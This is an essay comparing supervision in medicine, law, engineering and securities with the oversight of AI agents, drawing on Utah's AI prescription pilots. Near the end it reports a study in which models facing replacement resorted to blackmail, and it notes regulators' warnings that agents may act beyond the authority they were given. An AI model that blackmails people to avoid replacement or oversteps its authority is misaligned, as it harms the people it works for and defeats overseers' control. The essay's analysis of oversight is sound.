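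Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3*, a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if she ordered it or knowingly approved it. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if she knew of the misconduct in time to avoid or reduce its consequences but failed to act. A lawyer supervising the assistant who noticed the wrong deadline on day 20 and did nothing would therefore be responsible.

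Rule 5.1 works in much the same way, except that a junior lawyer can also lose their licence. Under Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer may follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable question of professional duty, but being told to destroy evidence would not be a defence.

These rules have no stages like those in medicine, and they don't specify how many documents a lawyer must check. They also apply beyond the firm's own staff, and the notes to Vermont's version, *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 5.3*, mention vendors that store client information. Ohio's supreme court has cited the model rule as establishing a duty to maintain office procedures that ensure delegated work is done properly, according to the notes to *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 5.3*.

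### Engineering: responsible charge and the seal

An engineer may put her seal, a stamp with her name and licence number, only on work that she did herself or that others did under her "responsible charge". The model law of the national council of US licensing boards defines that term as direct control and personal supervision of the work.

A graduate without a licence might do the calculations and drawings for a footbridge. The licensed engineer decides what loads the bridge must carry, follows the design as it develops, corrects it, and then seals and signs the plans. Public authorities generally require a seal before approving such a structure. An engineer who seals finished drawings after only glancing at them is guilty of "plan stamping", which licensing boards treat as misconduct. The National Society of Professional Engineers suggests judging an engineer's supervision by whether she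 could answer detailed questions about the engineering decisions.

An engineer's seal leaves little doubt about who is responsible for a design. In July 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed using two sets of shorter rods, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved drawings that showed the change but didn't check whether the connections could bear the load. The engineer who had sealed the structural plans and the project engineer under him lost their Missouri licences. In 1988 a state appeals court upheld the decision and rejected the claim that responsibility for the connections had passed to the fabricator.

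The formal requirements for supervision stay the same as a graduate engineer improves. The supervising engineer may give a trusted graduate more freedom, but she answers for every sheet she seals until he has a licence and can seal his own. However, most US engineers have no licence, and many states exempt those who design products for a manufacturer, such as car brakes, from the licence needed to design a structure such as a car park.

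### Securities: a named supervisor for every broker

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a brokerage firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with the law and FINRA's rules. The firm must assign each broker to a registered supervisor and keep a record of who held supervisory roles and when. It must also put its procedures in writing, and FINRA expects these to identify who is responsible for each review.

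At a brokerage firm, a principal, a manager registered to supervise, must review all transactions and record the review in writing. But the firm doesn't have to examine each one in detail if it has a sound system for concentrating on the greatest risks. If a broker moves a retired customer's savings into a risky fund, for example, such a system might pick out the trade because of the customer's age and the size of the transfer.

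The firm must also review certain messages and record who reviewed each one, when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. FINRA states that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". A principal may delegate parts of this work to unregistered staff but remains ultimately responsible for it.

To limit conflicts of interest, the rule also bars supervisors from supervising themselves, and from reporting to or having their pay set by someone they supervise. A one-person firm can't comply, so it must document why and explain how its arrangement is still adequate. FINRA presumes that a principal will be the on-site supervisor of only one main supervisory office. A firm that wants a principal to cover two must consider whether she has the capacity and time, and justify its decision in writing.

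Firms must inspect these offices at least once a year, and other branches at least every three years. The inspector can't work at the branch or report to anyone there, unless the firm is too small or its structure makes this impossible. A broker with a disciplinary record or other warning signs may need closer supervision. The rule doesn't give brokers more freedom after a set number of good years, although a risk-based review will probably select fewer of a careful broker's trades.

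### The four systems compared

| Profession | Who may delegate what | How closely the supervisor must watch | What relaxes supervision | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Attending physicians delegate parts of a patient's care to trainees | In person or by live link at first, then close at hand, then by later review | Repeated assessment of the trainee; a simpler case | The attending physician ultimately, with the trainee sharing responsibility |
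| Law | Lawyers delegate research, drafting and filing to junior lawyers or assistants | Reasonable efforts, with no fixed level | The lawyer's own judgement | A lawyer who supervised badly, or who ordered, approved or knowingly ignored misconduct; the firm may owe compensation |
| Engineering | Licensed engineers delegate calculations and drawings | Direct control during the work, then a seal | Nothing formal until the helper has a licence | The engineer who sealed the work |
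| Securities | Firms let brokers deal with customers; principals may delegate parts of message review | Written procedures, reviews in proportion to risk, and inspections | Lower risk and no warning signs | The firm has final responsibility for supervision; the principal answers for reviews she delegated |

Only medicine has a formal procedure for relaxing supervision before the trainee is fully qualified. Medicine also has the most research on whether supervision works.

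### A randomised trial on hospital rounds

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*, tested closer supervision for nine months in a large US teaching hospital. The 22 attending physicians each worked under two arrangements, in random order. In one, they joined the trainees' rounds to discuss patients already in hospital. In the other, they stayed away from those rounds but were available. The analysis covered 1,259 patients.

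| Result | Attending stayed away | Attending joined |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Time first-year trainees spent speaking | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| First-year trainees who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| First-year trainees who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior trainees who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attending physicians who rated the care highly | 80% | 100% |

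In a trial by Finn and colleagues, the error rate was 15% lower with closer supervision, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.21). They concluded that closer supervision did not significantly reduce errors, which doesn't mean it has no effect, because the trial was too small to tell. If the 15% reduction were real, a ward with 20 patients would have one fewer error about every three days, which many hospitals would want.

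The trial also compared a lot of supervision with slightly more. Attending physicians were always available, so the trial can't show what would happen if they weren't. The Hospitalist notes that the teams discussed new patients at the bedside under both arrangements, and that this was a single hospital whose programme emphasised trainees' autonomy. Supervisors also thought the care was better when they were present, which is another reason for caution, although the trial couldn't establish that it was safer.

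### How many operations one anaesthesiologist can cover

A much larger study, *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), examined what happens when a supervisor has more to watch. In many US hospitals, an anaesthesiologist supervises nurse anaesthetists in several operating theatres at once, and Medicare pays for this kind of direction for up to four cases at a time. The study drew on records from 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used sign-in times to calculate the average number of operations the anaesthesiologist was covering during each patient's surgery, then matched patients with similar health, operations and hospitals. They analysed 578,815 patients.

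The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication, such as heart problems, bleeding or infection.

| Operations covered at once | Patients who died or had a major complication | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% | 1 (the comparison group) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

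The difference between the first and last groups is 0.69 percentage points, or about one more patient harmed in every 145 operations. The added risk to one patient is small, but across a country it adds up to many patients. The saving is also large, because an anaesthesiologist who covers four theatres instead of two does the work of two supervisors.

Nobody assigned the workloads at random, so the matching may have missed some differences between the groups. The true effect would be larger if hospitals gave the sickest patients to anaesthesiologists with fewer cases, and smaller if busy days also meant tired surgeons and too few nurses. The researchers measured how many operations overlapped, but not what the anaesthesiologist did or failed to do. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s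 workload* that further work is needed to replicate the findings.

Japan's society of anaesthesiologists wants a much stricter ratio. It holds that a doctor who supervises a specially trained nurse shouldn't cover other rooms at the same time, according to *Anesthesia Assistants (Nurses and Non-nurses) in Japan*. The US study gives little support for going that far, since its main comparisons start with doctors who covered up to two operations.

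### Newer studies of trainees working alone

Studies published in 2026 found that trainees often do as well as their seniors, but supervisors had chosen which cases to give them. At Royal Papworth, Kumar and colleagues matched 803 heart operations led by consultants with 803 that trainees completed without a consultant scrubbed in. Six of the trainees' patients and 12 of the consultants' died in hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and long-term survival was similar.

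However, the comparison is biased in the trainees' favour. Kumar and colleagues left out 114 operations in which a consultant scrubbed in partway through, because of complications or to help the operation along. These were about one in eight of the trainee-led operations that began without a consultant scrubbed in, and they presumably included some of the most difficult. The results support a system in which a consultant can step in, but they don't show how patients would fare if no consultant were available.

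A simple comparison of supervised and unsupervised work can mislead. In *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, Goh, Png and colleagues (2026) followed patients at 77 hospitals in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Trainees led 8,309 operations with a consultant in the theatre and 3,056 without one. The risk of death over four months was about the same in both groups, but 5.0% of patients in the supervised group suffered acute kidney injury, compared with 1.8% in the unsupervised group. The consultants' presence is unlikely to have caused the extra injuries. More of the supervised group already had renal failure (9.3% compared with 6.1%), and the statistical adjustment for such differences was probably incomplete.

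Similar results should be expected if supervisors release trainees only when they are ready and keep the hardest cases under supervision, so such results don't show that supervision was unnecessary. Supervision also doesn't always make up for inexperience. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, a single-hospital study, found medication errors in only about 0.1% of cases, but supervised trainees had a markedly higher risk than attending anaesthesiologists.

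The time before a supervisor steps in may matter as well. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* examined three hospitals in Taiwan. Patients whom trainees managed alone for 30 to 120 minutes did no worse than those supervised earlier, but patients managed alone for more than 120 minutes were more likely to return within three days. This study wasn't randomised either, so the patients who spent longer with a trainee may have had more puzzling illnesses.

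The research supports having a supervisor who is within reach and has enough time to respond more strongly than it supports having one always in the room. The evidence for having a supervisor within reach is mostly observational, and the trial relevant to constant presence was small.

### Whether licensing protects the public or the profession

Critics have long argued that licensing keeps out competitors and raises prices. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. Some of that gap could reflect skills the survey didn't measure. A 2015 White House report concluded that most studies hadn't found that licensing improved quality or safety, though it cautioned that quality is hard to measure.

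Supervision rules can serve the same purpose, because a rule that only a doctor may supervise creates paid work for doctors. Nurse anaesthetists and anaesthesiologists in the US have fought over supervision for years. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion* reports that 22 states have opted out of a federal requirement for physician supervision of nurse anaesthetists, and that the two professions' associations are in court over it. The dispute is partly about pay, since nurses who work independently can argue for the same pay as doctors. Studies conflict on whether independent nurses are less safe, so each side can cite evidence.

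Boards that consist mainly of licence holders have an incentive to restrict competition from people without licences. North Carolina's dental board ordered people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, a service that many dentists sold. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the profession isn't immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

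The second complaint is that boards discipline too few people. In 2011 Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported that state medical boards had taken no action against more than half of roughly 10,700 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or withdrawn their right to treat patients there. The hospitals had already found a problem in these cases, so the boards can't simply reply that nobody had complained.

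The best reply to the critics is that licensing has saved lives in at least some cases. According to a 2020 study by D. Mark Anderson and his co-authors, deaths among mothers fell by about 7% because American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Defenders can also argue that a board influences more than the people it punishes, because a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful. That is plausible, but the threat is weaker if doctors know that boards seldom act.

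The criticism applies most strongly to rules on who may enter a profession or compete with it, and less to duties to supervise, keep records and answer for mistakes. A state could impose those duties without limiting the number of people who do the work, but someone would still have to be willing to enforce them.

### What patients and clients can do

A patient's first power is to refuse treatment, which she can do properly only if she knows who will treat her. The ACGME requires trainees and their supervisors to tell each patient their roles in her care. At Royal Papworth, all patients gave written consent to their surgery and to trainees' involvement. Kumar and colleagues don't say whether the patients knew that a trainee might operate without a consultant scrubbed in, though some would probably have wanted to know.

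Brokerage customers have a more specific safeguard. When a broker's office sends a customer's money to someone else or changes the address on the account, FINRA requires the firm to have a way to confirm this with the customer, notify her or follow up. She can then catch a fraud that the supervisor missed. The guests at the Hyatt Regency had no comparable chance, since people who walk across a structure rarely know who designed it. Such people depend on the engineer's duty to the public and on whoever inspects the work.

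After a mistake, a patient or client can complain to the licensing board, which may discipline the professional but usually can't award compensation. FINRA also requires firms to record, acknowledge and respond to every written customer complaint.

People seeking compensation generally have to sue or, for most brokerage customers, go to arbitration. Russell Localio and colleagues studied patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and estimated that fewer than 2% of injuries caused by negligence led to a malpractice claim. Most refusals by health insurers likewise go unappealed.

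Members of the public can also sit on the bodies that govern a profession, though their share of the seats varies widely. North Carolina's dental board had one consumer member out of eight at the time of the teeth-whitening case, which is close to what Arnstein called placation. The Medical Board of California has seven public members out of 15, and FINRA's rules give public representatives more board seats than industry representatives. Lay members can ask why a complaint has taken two years or why a board keeps giving the same doctor another chance. But they rely on professionals to explain whether a treatment was careless, so they have more influence over a board's priorities than over its technical judgements.

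## Which parts of professional supervision carry over to AI agents

The clinic's agent has no licence, so no board can examine it or strike it off, but most features of professional supervision have a rough equivalent in how operators control agents.

| Feature | Closest equivalent for an agent | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tested competence | Tests before release; approval for a defined task | A good score reveals less about untested work |
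| Graded release | Review before each action, then afterwards, then by sample | The record belongs to one version of the agent |
| Reserved acts | Blocked tools and compulsory human approval | The human decision can be a formality |
| Named responsible person | An overseer or manager linked to the agent's identity | One name may stand behind thousands of decisions |
| Discipline | Restricting, retraining, suspending or withdrawing the agent | The threat of it doesn't make the agent careful |
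| Duties to third parties | The designer's rules for the model, notices and incident reports | Only a person or company can owe the duty |

### What a test can show

A doctor who passes a licensing examination has also treated patients under supervision, so her result isn't the only evidence of her ability. A model's result is weaker evidence of ability. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) cites near-perfect scores by models on medical licensing questions, but also research in which performance fell significantly when the questions lacked familiar patterns. It also cites an analysis of evaluations of agents, which found that 83% covered technical correctness and only 5% covered behaviour over time.

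Testing agents one at a time can also be misleading. In another cited study, medical agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when working in a chain, because later agents built on earlier agents' errors.

A test is more useful when it covers a narrow job. According to the FSB's June draft, some banks "certify" an agent, meaning they approve it for use within defined boundaries, which they record in a register. This is more like trusting a trainee with one task than licensing a doctor.

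The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, accepts a similar test for generative AI. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all. She can first check the tool's summaries of a smaller set that she has read herself, and rely on the tool if they are accurate. This is sensible if the remaining contracts resemble the ones she checked. But the opinion is mainly about tools that produce text. If an agent also files documents with a court, accurate summaries don't show that it files the right ones.

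### Acts reserved for people

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has prohibited health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may make those decisions. Software can still approve a request. An insurer could enforce the rule by blocking its agent from sending a refusal until a clinician has signed it.

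The rule makes sense for insurers, which can save money by refusing care. It would be backwards for the clinic's blood thinners, because approving them is more dangerous than refusing them, whereas refusal is more dangerous for epilepsy tablets. A list of reserved acts therefore has to be based on the likely harm, which can differ from one medicine to the next.

Reserving a decision for a doctor also doesn't ensure that she thinks about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. SB 1120 requires the decision to take the patient's own history into account, which nobody could do in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum review time.

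### A name on the work

Legal ethics rules place responsibility for AI on the lawyer who uses it. In 2012 the American Bar Association changed "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3, and its Opinion 512 applies the rule to generative AI. A firm's managers must set clear policies on using the technology. Courts also hold lawyers responsible. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

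FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user intended, and that their steps can be hard to audit. It suggests that brokerage firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict them. But FINRA's supervision rule requires firms to assign a supervisor to each registered broker, and since an agent isn't a registered broker, a firm that wants a named supervisor for every agent has to assign one on its own initiative.

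A professional's name on a document can also be weak evidence of supervision. An AI system prescribes acne medicines in a Utah pilot run by Nolla Health. Each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The name may give a pharmacist someone to call, but an engineer who sealed drawings on the same basis would be guilty of plan stamping.

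Baum and colleagues give a better reason for holding someone responsible. They argue that whoever sets an agent's limits should have to answer for what it does, even if she isn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability". At the clinic, it would apply more to the manager who decided that blood thinners needed no approval than to a doctor whose name the software adds. It is a moral principle, however, and doesn't settle who pays compensation.

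### Discipline and duties to outsiders

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, write that when an agent exceeds its authority, a company can restrict the agent's permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it, or decommission it. These measures may prevent a repeat more reliably than reprimanding a person does.

The threat of losing a licence makes doctors careful before anything goes wrong, but there is little reason to expect the same of an agent. Threatening an agent with replacement could even backfire. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models from several developers in a simulated company that planned to replace them, and many resorted to blackmail. The scenario was contrived, but the result is a reason to doubt that threats are a good way to control agents. Penalties have to fall on the people and companies that can change how the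 agent works.

A person also needs to hold any duties to third parties. In Utah's first prescription pilot, for example, the pharmacist is a useful outsider. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, says pharmacists can clearly see which renewals are AI-generated and can refer any of them to a doctor. A pharmacist who knew about the man's ulcer could hold his blood thinner, and would have her own professional duty to do so.

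### The case for treating an agent as a trainee

Tests alone can't show whether an agent will handle real patients well. A doctor who reviews its proposals before they take effect can gather evidence of this without exposing patients to every mistake. Once the agent's record is good enough for one kind of request, such as thyroid tablets, the clinic can relax supervision there and have the doctor spend her time on other requests. The agent's freedom then depends on how it has performed.

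Kate Jones, who heads the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, described a similar progression in September 2026. According to Mondaq, she compared an agent first to an apprentice whose work you check completely, then to a colleague, and eventually to an employee who works independently within a set remit.

The arrangement should work better for agents than for trainees in some respects. The agent shared by 20 clinics handles as many requests in a day as a trainee would in about five weeks, so it builds a record much faster. When doctors find a fault, the supplier may also be able to correct it in every copy at once, whereas correcting one trainee doesn't teach the others.

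### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a trainee, an agent may be running on a different model after an update. If doctors check a random sample of 300 renewals and find no errors, this suggests an error rate below 1%, but only for the version they checked. At three minutes each, those checks take 15 hours. If the supplier changed the model every two months, they would take 90 hours a year, which 20 clinics could manage between them. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks per version, or 900 hours a year.

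The clinics could save some of that time by testing each new version on last year's requests, for which doctors already know the right answers. Supervisors can't test a trainee this way, because repeating a year's work would take too long. Doctors would still have to supervise some live work, because old requests won't show how the new version handles a kind of letter that nobody has sent before.

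Another problem is that copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 100 clinics each receive a hospital letter in a new format on the same Monday, and a trainee has a 5% chance of misreading it. If each clinic has its own trainee and their errors are unrelated, about five will misread it, and more than 15 almost never will. If the clinics instead use copies of one agent, and there is a 5% chance that the agent will misread the format, usually no clinic's copy will misread the letter, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 will.

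Both arrangements average five errors, but the second can harm many patients before anyone reacts. Real copies vary more than this, since an agent may take different steps on two attempts at the same task. Still, a supervisor can't treat 100 clean records from the same agent as 100 independent recommendations.

An agent's errors are also harder to predict than a trainee's. A supervising doctor usually gives a trainee easy cases first, which she recognizes because she once learned them herself, but her sense of difficulty may not apply to an agent. One professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues about asking AI agents, more than once, which clinical trials the same patient was eligible for. The agents sometimes listed four trials and sometimes none. A trainee this inconsistent would alarm a supervisor, and a good record on other questions would do little to reassure her.

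Baum and colleagues note that management theory assumes a manager can set goals, leave a competent subordinate to work and assess the result. This depends on a shared understanding, which the manager can check. People absorb their profession's values from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters. Overseers cannot rely on either with an agent.

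The immediate reasons for an action, which Baum and colleagues call "proximal", can therefore diverge from the broader plans and values behind it, which they call "distal". A self-driving car might brake and merge perfectly but fail to respect the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The clinic's agent might confirm that a prescription is valid and a check-up recent without establishing whether the tablets are safe for this patient, which is the purpose of both checks. Baum and colleagues conclude that the person in charge must spell out such purposes before the agent starts.

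Current agents can explain fluently why a rule matters, but the explanation is poor evidence of what they will do next. A trainee's explanation can also mislead, though a supervisor has had a lifetime of practice in judging people. If the clinic gives an agent more freedom, it should do so for one task and one version of the agent, based on checked results and not on an impression of good judgement.

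### The withdrawn advice on "synthetic employees"

The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested that banks using more agents should adapt their human resources controls "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The final guidance removed this advice and instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, CNA reports.

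Regulators and lawyers still compare AI agents to employees. Jones argued that no company would hire thousands of employees, give them access to customers and purchasing power, and only afterwards think about supervising them. Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend adapting employee governance to agents.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Jones uses the comparison to describe the preparation, supervision and accountability a company owes, and the FSB asks for all of these. The FSB says it dropped the phrase because it objects to predicting an agent's behaviour from experience with people. Chandrasekhar and colleagues seem alert to that danger, since they would supplement written instructions with technical barriers and regularly test whether an agent resists attempts to expand its authority, which few employers do with their staff. The FSB was probably right to drop the phrase,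 because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may assume it has common sense.

The June draft also included a form of earned trust that doesn't depend on the comparison. The draft suggested that banks use an AI system's track record to decide where it needs closer scrutiny, and reassess the system after changes to the model or its data. If the results were poor, a bank could supervise the system more closely or limit it to lower-risk work.

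### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing graded release on real patients. Its agreements with companies set aside laws on medicine, pharmacy, telehealth and other areas, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

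| Company | What its AI may do | How doctors' checks relax |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, as first listed | Before release for 250 patients, afterwards for the next 1,000, then by sample |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin | Before release for 100 patients, weekly afterwards for the next 400, then at least 10% each month |
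| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs | Before release at first, afterwards only in later phases |

Some acts remain reserved for clinicians. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that Doctronic's system may not handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a patient's treatment. The system must also refer a case to a doctor if the patient reports worrying symptoms or the system detects a possible drug interaction, according to Medical Economics (2026).

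Accounts of Doctronic's first stage differ. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes reviews for the first 250 patients, while ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* describes 250 reviewed decisions for each drug category. If 250 is the total, doctors would review only one or two patients per drug on average, far too few to justify trusting the system with each drug.

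Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, so they disagreed in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09). At the same rates, the invented clinic would have about 13 such disagreements among its 200 daily requests.

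The 91% agreement rate isn't strong evidence of safety, though a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the renewal was dangerous. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who may have been inclined to agree because they were judging a recommendation already made. The state has begun an independent review. The pilot was still in its first stage, with a doctor in the loop, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it, so the results don't yet show how patients fare without one.

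The state's medical licensing board had asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), calling such agreements controlled tests and pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That answer was fair for the first stage but becomes weaker at each later one. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

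The newer pilots address some of this criticism. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. This is closer to how a hospital promotes a trainee than a simple count of patients is. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's agreement also has clearer liability terms and third-party evaluation.

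Supporters argue that Utah can't wait for perfect evidence. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, one of the state's largest health systems, expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Delays in renewing prescriptions may harm patients, which is a good reason to run trials, but a shortage of providers also makes it tempting to relax review before the results justify it.

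### Why clinicians allow agents so little freedom

Utah is unusual. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI in the United States, and nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight. One described them as "0% autonomous". Even with a tool that cut the time for programming a brain implant from fifteen minutes to five, the clinician still did the final review.

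Interviewees gave several reasons. Clinicians remain liable for the outcome whatever the software recommends, and under US malpractice law they can be blamed both for following bad AI advice and for ignoring good advice. Medicine also leaves little room for error, since leaving out a drug's dose can be immediately dangerous. Interviewees didn't trust the available tests either, and one said the field still doesn't know which measures matter.

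Agents had made the most progress in paperwork such as billing and insurance authorisation, where mistakes rarely threaten a patient's safety. Many interviewees favoured starting there and moving to clinical work later, much as a trainee would. But a good record may not change clinicians' minds, because a doctor who is still liable for every renewal has reason to keep checking an agent even after it has handled 3,000 without a mistake.

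Only two interviewees were listed as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, although several others were physicians or had medical training. The study therefore describes opinion in the field better than it describes clinical practice. The interviews also ended in December 2025, a month before Utah's first pilot began. One interviewee doubted that anyone would ever want agents to go from diagnosing a patient to prescribing a medicine, but Nolla began doing roughly that for acne ten months later.

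### Licences for AI systems, developers and overseers

Some proposals would license the AI itself. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs as a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman and his co-authors ask whether it is time to license clinical AI much like human clinicians.

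Other proposals concern the people who build AI. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable models. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a body to license the developers of those models. *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, by the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma, instead proposes licensing AI engineers and making them liable for malpractice.

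A licence for a clinical agent would be useful because it could require tests before use, confine the agent to certain tasks and give patients somewhere to complain. Suspending the licence would stop every copy of the agent in the state, whereas a medical board has to discipline doctors one at a time. Utah's agreements already resemble temporary licences, since they set a scope, require reports and start with a 12-month term.

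John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, says AI that practises medicine on its own should meet standards as high as those for people, and doubts that it can. Even if it could, a regulator would have to decide whether a licence remained valid after the AI was updated. Requiring a new licence for every update would discourage suppliers from fixing faults, but never requiring one would soon leave the licence covering a system that nobody had examined. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices by letting manufacturers get certain planned changes to their AI approved in advance. Licensing can also protect established companies from competitors, as it has in other professions, and small suppliers would find the cost hardest to bear.

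The strongest objection to licensing the agent as a practitioner is that the licence might appear to make the agent responsible. An agent can't pay compensation or learn from disgrace, so a supplier could benefit from the agent's licensed status at no cost to itself. A permit held by the supplier or the clinic, covering a stated task and version, would have most of the same advantages without implying that the agent is responsible.

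A state could also license overseers, much as supervisors at brokerage firms must already register with FINRA. The exam could use planted errors to test whether candidates find mistakes, not just whether they know the rules. But the doctors who review Utah's renewals already have licences, and another licence wouldn't give them more time for each patient. Licensing would help mainly if it strengthened an overseer's position against her employer. A doctor who could lose her licence for approving 60 renewals between appointments would have good grounds to refuse.
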